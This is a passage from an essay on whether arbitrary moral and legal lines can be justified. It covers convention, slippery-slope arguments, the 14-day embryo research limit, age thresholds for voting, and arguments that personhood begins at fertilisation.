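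Dougherty's main example is a neighbourhood with no rule about noisy parties. Noise is clearly fine at 8 p.m. and clearly wrong at 3 a.m., but there is no millisecond at which it becomes wrong. Suppose midnight is a borderline time. One resident happens to stop the music then, another copies her a week later, and soon everybody does it. If the neighbours put up with this grudgingly, Dougherty thinks nothing has changed morally. But if they all come to accept midnight as the proper time, and everyone knows that they do, he thinks noise becomes permissible until midnight and wrong after it.

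The explanation lies in what Dougherty calls normative powers, which let people take on obligations, as they do by promising, and give up claims against others, as a landowner does by letting people cross a field. When the neighbours accept the midnight rule, each gives up any claim to quiet before midnight and takes on a duty to be quiet afterwards. They could have done the same by voting at a residents' meeting, but Dougherty argues that they don't need a meeting if everyone already accepts the rule.

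Picking a time alone would not work as well. Dougherty points out that an arbitrary moral choice may disadvantage someone, and that the chooser can't give them a reason for that particular choice. We are often happier to toss a coin. He suggests this is because everyone can see that a coin is unbiased, whereas a host who "arbitrarily" settles on 1 a.m. may simply want a longer party. His suggestion also supports fixing legal lines publicly, before anyone knows who will fall just on the wrong side.

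One objection, which Floris and Timmer raised about moral status, is that conventions have often supported prejudice. Dougherty agrees that a privileged group can't create a duty to preserve its privileges by endorsing a code that protects them. He also holds that oppressed people don't usually give up their claims by accepting a code that requires them to defer to others. But he doesn't say which conventions are unjust, so we need another way to identify them before we can rely on a convention.

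Dissent is another difficulty. If some neighbours want to sleep at 10 p.m. and say so, the majority can't give up their claims for them. Dougherty thinks the convention can still bind the early sleepers if they accept that the majority should decide such things, or if they had an easy chance to object and didn't take it. He adds that people may keep quiet just to avoid a quarrel. This matters most where prejudice is strong, because those whom a convention harms may have the most to lose by speaking up.

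The most important limit for this subject is that people can give up only their own claims. The neighbours can permit noise because the claims to quiet are their own. But if a fetus is a borderline person, any claim it has against being killed belongs to the fetus, and the community can't give it up. Dougherty concludes that no convention of this kind could make a borderline abortion clearly permissible. The community could take on a duty to avoid such abortions, which would seriously restrict women's freedom. Or it could bind itself not to punish them, but the moral status of those abortions would be as unclear as before.

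This limit also applies beyond abortion. A convention about which beings have moral status is always made by those who already have it, and an animal or an infant can't accept or reject the terms. People who are safely above a line don't gain authority over beings who may be just below it by agreeing on where to draw it. If convention has a place there, it must be justified in some other way, such as by the need for a rule that doctors and courts can apply.

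### Will an arbitrary line hold?

Even a well-justified line may do little good if people won't keep to it. Opponents of a practice often say that once we allow it, nothing will stop us from allowing something much worse. In *Which slopes are slippery?* (1995, first published in 1985), Bernard Williams distinguishes two versions of this complaint. People who make the horrible result argument object to what lies at the bottom of the slope, while those who make the arbitrary result argument object to there being a slope at all, because any stopping place on it would be arbitrary.

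Williams also distinguished between reasonable and effective distinctions. A distinction is reasonable if there is a decent argument for it, and effective if people will hold to it. A rule that allows speeding only when it is safe draws a reasonable distinction, but too many drivers would decide that they were safe. There is hardly any argument for treating 31 miles an hour differently from 30, yet police and drivers can apply that distinction easily enough. It can therefore be reasonable to adopt a line because it is effective, even if there is no good argument for its exact position. This answers the arbitrary result argument, provided that the line is effective.

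The economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation of why some lines are easier to maintain than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer was better in itself, but each stood out, so each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling thought that rivers and round numbers work the same way in bargaining and war. A ban on all poison gas is easier to maintain than a ban on most of it, because allowing "some gas" raises the question of how much. Someone who gives up a conspicuous stopping place may not find another nearby.

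Admitting that a line is arbitrary needn't weaken it. If everyone knows that a line was set at 30 because 30 is a convenient round number, they learn nothing new from a proof that 31 is no more dangerous. But moving a line that depends on being conspicuous can weaken it, because people may no longer expect it to stay put.

### Experiments on slippery slopes

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) examines what makes people find these arguments convincing. It uses Bayesian decision theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability. If legalising one drug would raise the chance of some bad outcome from 1 to 3 per cent, then 2 per cent of that outcome's harm counts against legalisation, and we can compare it with the benefits. The strength of a slippery-slope argument therefore depends on the facts, so we need not dismiss all such arguments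 as fallacies.

In their first experiment, the probability of the slide had a robust effect on how people rated such arguments. In two further experiments, people found an argument stronger when similar items had been put in the same category. The last experiment was correlational. The more confident participants were in their judgements about categories, the stronger they found the argument, and the size of this effect depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

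In one of the team's tasks, Jefferson reports, participants decided whether a region deserved the status of an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty, based on how many species of wild animal lived there. The experimenters then told some who had said no that a region with a similar number of species had received the status. A significant number changed their minds about the region they had rejected. In another task, about punishing crimes, participants found slippery-slope arguments more convincing when the beginning and end of the slope were more alike.

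These results suggest how a real slide could happen. Each decision becomes a precedent that shifts people's idea of where the category ends. Williams borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Experts accepted Han van Meegeren's increasingly poor forgeries of Vermeer because they compared each new one with a group of "Vermeers" that already included his earlier fakes. They saw how bad the latest ones were only when they set all the forgeries aside.

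But the experiments don't show that legal lines tend to slip. The researchers acknowledged that similarity is much easier to measure when counting species than in most moral questions. Participants also had to judge how many species were enough, whereas a speed limit or an age of majority is a specified number. People may also find an argument convincing even if its prediction is false.

Jefferson argues that a slide down a slippery slope is most likely when the first step closely resembles the bad outcome, but then there is probably something wrong with the first step itself. She thinks an honest critic should say so, and use the slippery slope only as an additional argument. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, adds that people mostly use slippery slope arguments to defend the status quo by making us afraid of change, though change can be for the better.

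### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Williams illustrated the horrible result argument with research on human embryos left over from fertility treatment. The law limits how long scientists may experiment on them, but opponents predicted that the period would keep growing until scientists were experimenting on developed embryos. We can now check that prediction against more than forty years of history.

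In 1984, a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979. The Warnock Report described development as a continuous process in which, biologically, no single stage stood out as the place to stop. But the committee thought it had to make a precise decision to calm public anxiety.

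Medical bodies had suggested several limits, including the end of implantation, when the embryo has attached to the womb, and day 17, when the nervous system begins to form. The committee chose a limit just before the usual appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout. After about this time, an embryo can no longer split into twins. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* reports that Warnock freely admitted the number was arbitrary, though the committee hadn't picked it at random. She said that a clear limit was necessary and that "everyone can count up to 14".

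Warnock's defence fits the three questions well. The purpose was to allow some research under rules that inspectors could enforce and the public could trust. Facts about development gave a range, at least for people who thought early embryos deserved some protection but less than a child. And 14 days was a good choice because it was two whole weeks and easy to check. Parliament made the limit law in 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's regulator, explains that research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The second condition covers any embryo that develops unusually fast.

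Prijić-Samaržija (2004), in *Embryo Experimentation and Sorites Paradoxes*, gives a stronger defence of the 14-day limit. She distinguishes malign arbitrariness, such as claiming that people become tall at exactly 184 centimetres, from the benign kind, which puts a line at the edge of a grey area, where doubt ends. She argues that if the end of twinning is what matters morally, day 14 is a benign choice because the uncertainty is over by then. But a cautious lawmaker who wanted to avoid experimenting on an individual human being would stop where the grey area begins. Prijić-Samaržija argues more convincingly that embryos in the laboratory developed more slowly than those in the womb, so at 14 days they had not yet formed a streak. Both defences assume that twinning matters, which many opponents of embryo research reject.

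For more than 25 years, the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists. They had no prospect of keeping embryos alive that long, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. In 2016, two research groups, one in Britain and one in the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. The previous record was about a week. By 2018, Appleby and Bredenoord were already discussing doubling the limit in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*

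The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence scientists in many countries, had listed embryo research beyond 14 days among the work that nobody should do. In 2021, it took this research off the list without setting a new limit. *Human embryo research*, an article by the British law firm Bristows, notes that the new guidelines called for meaningful public discussion to inform any change in regulation. In 2023, the Health Council of the Netherlands advised its government to adopt a 28-day limit, and in 2024 the HFEA recommended the same limit for Britain. The regulator hoped the change would help scientists understand miscarriage, genetic conditions and early development, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

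In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days after its own review. This would give researchers more scope to study early organ formation and the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Scientists who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of their licence. The proposal combines a picked line with case-by-case judgement, since some projects would get less than the 30-day maximum. Parliament hasn't changed the law, so the limit in Britain is still 14 days.

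### Was the limit a slippery slope?

Opponents of embryo research can fairly say they predicted much of this. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion research group, recalls that critics of the 14-day rule warned from the start that it was a slippery slope. Few scientists opposed the limit while they couldn't reach it, and calls to extend it multiplied soon after they could. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, asks whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She also objects that the public hears about the benefits of research beyond 14 days from the scientists who stand to gain most from it.

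The years before 2016 are therefore poor evidence that an arbitrary line can hold, because hardly anyone could cross it. The decade since is better evidence. According to *Key Messages* (2026), a Nuffield Council briefing, researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because they can't keep them alive. In Williams's terms, the line has been effective in the laboratory, although people still argue for a different one.

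The proposed change also doesn't look much like a sorites argument, which would move the limit from 14 days to 15 because the two are so close, and then to 16 for the same reason. The Dutch council and the HFEA instead proposed doubling the limit in one step and gave reasons for it. Pressure to extend the limit might have arisen even if the original had been perfectly principled, since scientists wanted to know what happens after day 14 regardless of how Warnock's committee had chosen the number. The later move from 28 days to 30 is a smaller step of the kind that worries critics, and one could ask why the next review shouldn't add another two days. The answer will depend on whether there is a reason to stop at 30 days as well as reasons to extend the limit that far.

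Whether the new reasons are good depends on what the old limit was for. If experimenting on an embryo becomes wrong when the primitive streak appears, better laboratory techniques can't make it right, and the critics are correct that scientists are asking to cross a moral boundary because they have reached it. But if the limit was a compromise between respect for embryos and the value of research, better techniques are relevant, because stopping at 14 days meant losing almost no knowledge in 1990 and may now mean losing a good deal. Warnock's committee gave some support to both readings, since it pointed to the streak but also said that no stage of development was more important than the others.

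We can't learn from one country's history what would have happened under a different rule. If Parliament had banned embryo research altogether in 1990, scientists might have pressed just as hard to be allowed the first 14 days. It is also hard to learn from comparing countries. As pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026) notes, some ban the research completely and others have no legal time limit, but these countries also differ in how much research they do and in what their citizens believe about embryos.

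Many of the strongest opponents would have objected to the 14-day limit on embryo research even if it had been permanent. The Charlotte Lozier Institute says that the debate over 14 days distracted people from the alternative, a "0-day rule" under which scientists would leave human embryos alone. Its main objection is to allowing the research at all.

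## Is it unjust to fix adulthood by age?

Unlike a speed limit, which applies to every driver, an age limit gives rights to some people and withholds them from others. In most countries, people gain the right to vote on their eighteenth birthday. Philosophers long took such lines for granted. In *The Child in the Moral Order*, Schrag (1977) complained that even the fiercest opponents of paternalism (restricting people's choices for their own good) accepted it without hesitation for children. He thought they had rested "an enormous philosophical weight" on the distinction between adults and children without ever examining its basis.

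### The case for equal rights

By then some American writers were attacking the distinction itself. The teacher John Holt and the psychologist Richard Farson argued in the mid-1970s that children should have every right adults have, including the rights to vote, work for pay and choose where to live. The philosopher Howard Cohen defended the same conclusion in *Equal Rights for Children* (1980). These writers became known as child liberationists.

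Cohen was willing to let rights depend on ability. But he denied that any ability separates all adults from all children, since some teenagers reason better than some adults. He therefore called every age line arbitrary.

Babies are a problem for this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some liberationists seem to admit this. If only older children are capable enough to have adult rights, then there should be a line, and their complaint is that the law draws it too late.

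Liberationists also argue that the law helps create the incapacity used to justify it. A 15-year-old may think as clearly as an adult but have had little practice making decisions, because adults have made most of them. If so, withholding rights because of inexperience prolongs it. This argument supports giving teenagers some choices earlier, especially where mistakes would do little harm, but it doesn't extend to toddlers, who would not become competent voters by practising.

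### Age as a stand-in for competence

David Archard, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on children's rights, agrees with Cohen that age doesn't matter in itself. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, quotes his remark that denying people rights merely for being young would be as wrong as denying them to people shorter than average. Archard's first reply to Cohen is that the law uses age only because it goes together with competence, which does matter.

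Archard's second reply is to the objection that people just on either side of the line are alike. Critics who raise it usually accept that small children are too young for adult rights and that middle-aged people are not, so they accept that there is a real difference for a threshold to mark. Archard regards the similarity between people near the line as a drawback that comes with having a threshold.

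The most serious problem with a fixed voting age may be that it excludes people who are already competent to vote, rather than that it separates people of nearly the same age. Someone a month short of 18 who isn't yet competent loses nothing they were entitled to, however closely they resemble their slightly older classmates. Competent people below the voting age, some of them only 15, have the strongest complaint, and they can ask why the state doesn't assess them individually.

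Archard gives four reasons against individual tests. Testing everyone would be an enormous task, and people would struggle to agree on a procedure. The test might be biased against some groups, and the officials in charge might be corrupt or use it for their own ends. He thinks these problems cannot be overcome.

### Counting the mistakes

None of the four reasons is that an age limit would sort people more accurately. It might be much less accurate, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a country has 1,000 people at each age from 15 to 19, and the share who are competent to vote is 50 per cent at 15, 65 per cent at 16, 80 per cent at 17, 90 per cent at 18 and 95 per cent at 19. Then 3,800 of these people are competent and 1,200 are not.

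A voting age of 16 wrongly excludes the 500 competent 15-year-olds. It also wrongly includes everyone aged 16 to 19 who isn't competent:

350 + 200 + 100 + 50 = 700.

A voting age of 18 wrongly includes only 100 + 50 = 150 people, but it wrongly excludes many more:

500 + 650 + 800 = 1,950.

Suppose instead that the country tests all 5,000 people, and that the test is wrong about 10 per cent of those who are competent and 10 per cent of those who aren't. It wrongly excludes 380 people and wrongly includes 120.

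| Rule (invented figures) | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly included | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote from 16 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Vote from 18 | 1,950 | 150 | 2,100 |
| Test with 10 per cent errors | 380 | 120 | 500 |

This imperfect test makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than either age limit. It would let in more incompetent people than a voting age of 18 only if its error rate rose above 12.5 per cent, and it would make as many mistakes in total as a voting age of 16 only if that rate reached 24 per cent.

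If people could take the test up to three times, it would wrongly include more of them and wrongly exclude fewer, but it would still make far fewer mistakes than either age limit. If each attempt were independent, an incompetent person would have a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once in three tries. The test would then wrongly include about 325 people and wrongly exclude about four.

On these figures, raising the limit from 16 to 18 excludes 550 incompetent people but also 1,450 competent ones. That is worth doing only if wrongly including someone is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly excluding someone. It is easy to believe that wrongly granting a licence to drive a lorry is that much worse than wrongly refusing one, but hard to believe the same about a single vote.

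### What is wrong with testing?

The test's errors might not fall on people at random, in which case a 10 per cent error rate may be less harmless than it sounds. Suppose that one in ten of the competent people in the example belongs to an ethnic minority. That makes 380 people, the same number that the test wrongly excludes. The test could therefore exclude every competent member of the minority and no other competent person, with the same overall error rate.

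Officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until federal law ended the practice in the 1960s. An age limit is much harder to abuse in this way because officials only have to check a birth certificate, which leaves little room for unfair judgment. People wrongly excluded by an age limit also know when they will get the vote, whereas someone who fails an unfair test may never get it.

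Archard's point about scale is weaker, because many states already test drivers one at a time. Godwin (2011), in *Children's Oppression, Rights and Liberation*, argues that the state should bear the burden of testing competence, because relying on age risks seriously wronging people by denying them their rights. This answers the complaint about expense well, but it doesn't remove the danger of abuse. A government could rig a test for voters to stay in power, which it couldn't do with a driving test.

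The need to agree on a procedure is a problem for age limits as well as competence tests. If people can't agree on what makes a voter competent, we can't say how often a test goes wrong, but we also can't say that age correlates with competence, which is Archard's reason for using age.

A country could combine the two methods by giving everyone the vote at 18 and letting younger people take the test. With the same invented figures, this would wrongly exclude 195 people and wrongly include 255. These 450 errors are slightly fewer than if everyone took the test, because so many 18- and 19-year-olds are competent that a test would misjudge more of them than the age rule does. The combined method would also require 3,000 tests instead of 5,000, and no official could take the vote away from an adult. The test could still favour teenagers from particular schools or families.

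Roman lawyers faced a similar choice. A boy without a father had a guardian until he reached puberty. The jurist Gaius reported in the second century AD that one school of lawyers, the Sabinians, judged puberty by a boy's physical development, while their rivals, the Proculians, fixed it at 14. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian set the age at 14 for boys because he considered physical inspection indecent. The law already used 12 for girls. Since guardianship was meant to end at puberty, inspection was presumably the more accurate method. Justinian gave up some accuracy to spare boys an indignity, a drawback of testing that Archard doesn't list.

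Cohen proposed avoiding both age limits and tests by letting children borrow the abilities they lack from agents, who would advise them on how to use their rights. Archard objects that if children must follow the advice, the agent is making the choice, but if they may ignore it, they are no safer than before. He adds that a child who can tell good advice from bad doesn't need an adviser. That last point doesn't follow, because most adults can pick a sensible doctor and listen to their advice even though they couldn't diagnose an illness themselves. A 14-year-old might be able to do this too, but a baby couldn't, so Cohen's proposal would still need a line somewhere.

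### Different ages for different rights

Archard adds two conditions to his defence of age limits. People should acquire rights in stages, because buying something in a shop takes less understanding than getting married. The stages should also be consistent, so that if the law trusts people with one decision, it doesn't deny them another that takes no more ability. It would make no sense, for example, to let young people risk death in the armed forces but not let them refuse medical treatment.

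Many countries already have staged age limits. In New Zealand, according to the legal website Verfassungsblog (2022), people can marry at 16, join the armed forces at 17, and vote, buy alcohol and enter contracts at 18. Voting does not obviously take more ability than going to war, so Archard's second condition gives some reason to question these limits.

Psychologists have found evidence for staging. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. They measured cognitive capacity with tasks such as repeating digits in reverse order and listing as many words as possible in a minute. They measured psychosocial maturity, which includes self-control, by asking participants about resisting pressure from friends and testing whether they would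 wait for a larger reward and how long they paused before their first move in a puzzle.

Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and then levelled off in every country except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18 in the sample as a whole, but the pattern varied a good deal between countries, and in Jordan and Kenya maturity was not significantly linked to age. The researchers suggested one legal boundary, perhaps at 16, for decisions that people can make calmly, and another, at 18 or later, for situations where excitement, time pressure or other people may distort their judgement.

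If an ability kept improving at the same rate throughout life, it would give no reason to draw the line at one age rather than another. But if it levels off at about 16, raising the voting age from 16 to 18 excludes people without making voters much more competent. This doesn't rule out a limit below 16, because fourteen-year-olds may already reason well enough to vote, even if they will reason better in two years.

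The results for self-control are less helpful to defenders of age limits. Age accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity. The true link may be stronger, because short laboratory tasks are imprecise, but this is still weak support for using age as a sign of self-control. The researchers also compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up. And repeating digits in reverse order is very different from voting. The researchers said that their science should inform legal age limits but not dictate them.

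### Who decides how much competence is enough?

Even with a perfect measure of competence, we would still have to decide how much of it people need. The American philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this problem in a 1979 paper about people with mild intellectual disabilities. He asked why people of average intelligence may restrict the choices of those who are less intelligent, if a group of geniuses may not do the same to everyone else.

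One answer is that competence requires only enough ability. People who understand a contract well enough to sign it gain no further right to sign it by being more intelligent. But Wikler pointed out that a society decides how complicated its contracts are. It could simplify them so that more people could understand them, or complicate them until only geniuses could. The threshold for competence therefore depends partly on how much effort the majority will make to include others.

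This applies to voting too. In the invented example, 65 per cent of 16-year-olds were competent to vote, but a country could raise that figure by teaching politics earlier or making its ballot papers clearer. Whether someone can cope with the existing system is still a matter of fact, but a government that has made voting needlessly difficult can't fairly treat the resulting incompetence as a natural feature of being 16.

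Wikler's problem is most serious for people who will never reach the usual standard. McDonough and Taylor (2021), in *Disabling Intervention*, criticise philosophers for justifying paternalism in education on the assumption that every pupil can develop the reasoning and independence considered normal in adults. This assumption leaves out pupils with intellectual disabilities. If the threshold is a level of competence rather than an age, we also cannot console these pupils with the thought that everyone passes it in time.

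### Does age matter in itself?

Archard and Cohen both think age matters only as a sign of something else. Franklin-Hall calls this the Standard View and rejects it. He thinks it explains why we may restrict young children but works badly from about 14 to 18. Abilities vary so much among teenagers and among adults that age becomes a dubious guide to who is reasonable. If we set a standard high enough for most teenagers to fail, such as having critically examined their own values, many adults would fail it too, and we would not treat them like children.

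Franklin-Hall thinks this leaves liberals with a dilemma about education. Parents and schools put a lot of pressure on teenagers to give them much more than the minimum they need to run their own lives. If that minimum is enough to entitle teenagers to an adult's independence, much of the pressure is hard to justify.

His solution is to consider a person's life as a whole. He argues that restricting people at the beginning of their lives intrudes on their autonomy much less than restricting them later. We may therefore treat a 16-year-old more paternalistically than a 40-year-old even if the two have the same psychological abilities.

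If this is right, even a teenager as capable as any adult can't complain that a school-leaving age is arbitrary merely because it depends on age. But the early part of life has no sharp end, so lawmakers would still have to pick an age. The argument is also weaker for teenagers with a terminal illness, who may have no later life in which to make their own choices. And it applies only to restrictions meant for the young person's own good. We keep 16-year-olds in school for their own sake, but the usual reason for denying them a vote is to protect everyone else from badly informed choices. A defence of the voting age therefore has to rely mainly on competence.

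### Voting at 16 in New Zealand

A campaign group called Make It 16 tested that defence in New Zealand, where the law protects people from age discrimination once they turn 16. The group asked the courts to declare that a voting age of 18 was inconsistent with this protection. The government could defend the limit only by showing that it was reasonable and "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society".

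In *Make It 16 Incorporated v Attorney-General* (2022), the Attorney-General argued, much as Justice Holmes had, that the line had to go somewhere and that a voting age of 18 was within the range of reasonable choices. The majority of the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that this was not enough. Since the law's protection began at 16, the government had to explain why it had chosen 18 and not 16 or 17, and the Attorney-General admitted that he had not tried to. The judges also had a report from the Children's Commissioner that used the findings of Icenogle and colleagues and classed voting as a decision people make calmly. That classification is open to dispute because election campaigns can be very emotional, but voters usually have weeks to decide.

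The court declared that the government had not justified the limit. The declaration did not change the voting age, and the court left open whether the government could justify the limit later with better evidence. One judge, Stephen Kós, dissented in part because he thought an explicit right to vote in parliamentary elections at 18 took priority over the general protection from discrimination. He agreed with the others about local elections.

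A Canadian court had reached the opposite result twenty years earlier, when two 16-year-olds challenged the voting age in Alberta. It accepted that any age limit would exclude some people who could vote sensibly and include some who couldn't. It upheld the minimum age of 18 partly because people of that age would have finished their school social studies courses. The New Zealand judges distinguished the case because Canadian law set no age at which protection from discrimination began, and because the Alberta court had not seen the newer evidence about maturity.

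The New Zealand court came close to accepting the arbitrariness objection by requiring the government to defend a particular age. But it never suggested that every age limit is unjust, and its demand depended on another age limit that nobody had to defend. In 1993, a parliamentary committee had kept the lower limit of 16 for discrimination claims because it couldn't identify every way removing it might harm young people. If Parliament had set that limit at 17, the court would have had no similar reason to ask why 16-year-olds couldn't vote.

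### Voting at 16 in Britain

The British government wants to lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections. People aged 16 and 17 can already vote for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, but the voting age for the House of Commons is still 18. The Representation of the People Bill would lower it to 16 and let people register from 14, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026). The Commons had approved the Bill by early September 2026, and BOVF's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026) reports that the Lords were still examining it in committee on 24 November.

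One amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would set the voting age at 17 instead of 16. Its sponsors, Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox, said they wanted "to probe why 16 has been chosen". Lord Udny-Lister proposed keeping 18, so that people could vote and stand for the Commons at the same age. Archard's second condition doesn't require the two ages to match, since being a member of Parliament plausibly takes more ability than voting for one.

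The best answers to the two baronesses may have little to do with competence. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) argues that people are more likely to vote, and to go on voting, if they start while still living at home and going to school. In Austria, Scotland and Germany, people who got the vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to vote in their twenties than those who first voted at 18. The society campaigns for votes at 16, and other differences between these groups may explain part of the result. General elections can be up to five years apart, so even with a voting age of 16, some people would be nearly 21 before they first voted in one. Still, the argument gives a reason to prefer 16 to 18, and a weaker one to prefer it to 17, since a lower limit lets more people vote before they leave home.

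*UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (Llewelyn, 2026) reports that critics have accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise", or changing who can vote for its own advantage, by lowering the voting age. When several ages are defensible, a party can choose the one that suits it and truthfully say that the line had to go somewhere. But a party that expects to lose from votes at 16 has the same kind of motive for defending 18. Parliament could reduce suspicion of both sides by delaying any change until after the next election, when nobody can be sure which party the new voters will favour.

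## Is fertilisation the only start of personhood that is not arbitrary?

Politicians can compromise on an age limit of 16 or 18 because hardly anyone thinks that adulthood truly begins on either birthday. But many opponents of abortion think that personhood does have a true beginning. They argue that it must be fertilisation, because that is the only candidate that doesn't look arbitrary.

The argument for fertilisation works by eliminating the alternatives. If personhood begins with sentience, we have to decide how much brain activity is enough. If it begins at viability, when a fetus could survive outside the womb, it depends on hospital equipment. If it requires self-awareness, newborn babies aren't persons either. The philosopher Michael Tooley accepted that conclusion, as McBrayer reports, but most people find it appalling. According to course notes from Pomona College, Christopher Kaczor,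 a philosopher who opposes abortion, thinks conception is the one bright line because there is clearly no person before it and there is one afterwards.

Ruling out the other candidates shows that personhood begins at fertilisation only if one of the candidates has to be right. In a 1984 passage that Conee examines in *Metaphysics and the Morality of Abortion* (1999), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described an assumption that would require this, though he rejected it. The assumption is that a person's existence is all-or-nothing, so that at every moment you either definitely exist or definitely don't. If that is true, there must be a sharp line where your existence began. Birth is an implausible place for it, and so is any point in pregnancy, so we may be led to conception. But if a person can come into existence by degrees, there may be no such line.

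The American philosopher Francis Beckwith (2009), in *Anti-Abortion Arguments*, holds that his criticisms of each proposed "decisive moment" are enough to refute gradualism too. They aren't enough by themselves, because gradualists never proposed a decisive moment. Beckwith would have to show that nothing a fetus gains during pregnancy, such as a brain or the ability to feel, adds anything to its moral status. That is much harder than showing that no single gain is decisive.

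### A weak argument and a strong one

The weak form of the argument for fertilisation is the sorites argument that works back from a newborn one day at a time. Thomson's acorn analogy is a good answer to it.

The strong form makes no use of tiny steps. Patrick Lee, Robert George and Kaczor have defended versions of it, which run roughly like this:

1. At fertilisation, a new human organism begins to exist.
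2. That organism is the same individual as the later child and adult.
3. Every human organism is a rational kind of being, whatever it can do at the moment.
4. Every being of a rational kind has full moral status.
5. So a human being has full moral status from fertilisation.

The argument doesn't rely on the line-drawing fallacy, because it would be just as strong if fetuses developed in a few sudden leaps. Critics therefore have to reject one of its premises.

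Pruss (2003), in *I Was Once a Fetus*, defends the first two steps with an argument about the embryo, which he names Bob. Within about a day of fertilisation, Bob is a new organism, genetically distinct from both parents and not a part of either. An organism that has never died still exists, and Bob grew but never died, so Bob still exists. The only large animal where Bob should now be is Pruss, so Pruss is Bob.

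Someone could reply that Pruss is really a soul or a brain and that Bob is only his body. Pruss answers that if he were a brain, his wife could kiss him only during brain surgery. He also says that Bob surely could not have been alive one millisecond and gone the next. That is a tolerance premise, and it would also count against Bob's beginning to exist from one millisecond to the next. But Pruss doesn't need it, because Bob's history contains growth and nothing that looks like a death, which is good evidence that Bob survived.

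For the third step, Kaczor appeals to the kind of thing a human being is. *Abortion Rights* (Lu, 2018), a review of a book-length debate between Kaczor and the British lawyer Kate Greasley, traces this idea to Aristotle. On this view, calling an embryo potentially rational describes its nature now rather than predicting that it will reason one day. Similarly, "human beings have two legs" describes our species and remains true when a child is born without legs. A common objection is that a potential president doesn't have a president's rights. Kaczor replies that he calls the embryo "a person with potential", not a potential person.

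An advantage of this view is that it explains why a newborn, a professor and someone with a severe intellectual disability all have the same moral status. Each is human, and nobody is more human than anyone else. That equality is much harder to explain if moral status depends on mental abilities.

Lu's claim that nothing can gain a rational nature and remain the same being also has strange consequences. Tooley imagined a serum that would turn an ordinary kitten into a cat that could reason. On Lu's view, the injection would end the kitten's existence and put a new animal in its place. This is hard to believe, because the kitten would seem to live through the change without interruption. If it does survive and become a person, then an animal can acquire personhood, and perhaps a human embryo acquires it too.

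Readers who are suspicious of natures may prefer Secular Pro-Life's suggestion to think of human DNA instead, since a being either has it or doesn't. But human DNA alone isn't enough to make something a person. As Conee points out, a man kills numerous human cells when he shaves.

### Is fertilisation arbitrary too?

In *Arguments about Abortion* (2017), Greasley argues that the complaint about arbitrariness also applies to her opponents. She calls the view that personhood begins all at once "punctualism". Life Training Institute's *Book Review* (2018), written by an opponent of abortion, describes three objections she raises to punctualists who say personhood begins at conception.

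Her first charge is that they rely on an irrelevant property, that of belonging to a species whose typical adults can reason. Her second is that they treat like cases differently, since a human fetus is no more sentient or intelligent than a cat fetus. The reviewer replies that the two are not alike, because only the human fetus has a rational nature. This answers the second charge only if we can also answer the first by explaining why a rational nature matters before its owner can reason. Both charges are about the choice of property, so they would remain even if fertilisation happened in an instant.

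Fertilisation doesn't happen in an instant, which is the basis of Greasley's third charge. A writer named Barash, quoted in National Catholic Register's *The Moment of Conception*, goes through the stages and asks "Now?" after each one. The membranes of sperm and egg fuse. An electrical change in the egg's membrane keeps other sperm out, and longer-lasting changes then block them at its outer coat. The egg draws the sperm in. Some hours later, often more than 24, the genetic material of the two cells gradually combines. Greasley asks how far the sperm must penetrate before there is a person, and why that distance matters more than a slightly shorter one.

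The Life Training Institute's reviewer answers that fertilisation has a definite end, when the egg ceases to exist and a new human being begins. SSFL's *Fertilization is a gradual process*, a tutorial from an anti-abortion group at Stanford, gives a more careful reply. It accepts that fertilisation takes hours, but says that personhood begins when the organism does, and that this must happen at a discrete moment because being an organism is "binary".

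But a property that doesn't come in degrees can still have borderline cases. Death doesn't come in degrees, yet it can be unclear exactly when a dying person has died. It might also be unclear for some hours whether an egg has become a new organism. One could reply, as epistemicists do, that there is an exact moment we can't identify, but one could say the same about the start of sentience.

Greasley's point does little to weaken the strong argument. The unclear period lasts about a day, and no woman has an abortion on that day, because she can't yet know that she is pregnant. Supporters can admit that the start of personhood is slightly vague and still maintain that a person exists by the end of that day. They must give up the claim that fertilisation is better than the other candidates because it is perfectly sharp, but their argument doesn't depend on that claim.

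### What twins show

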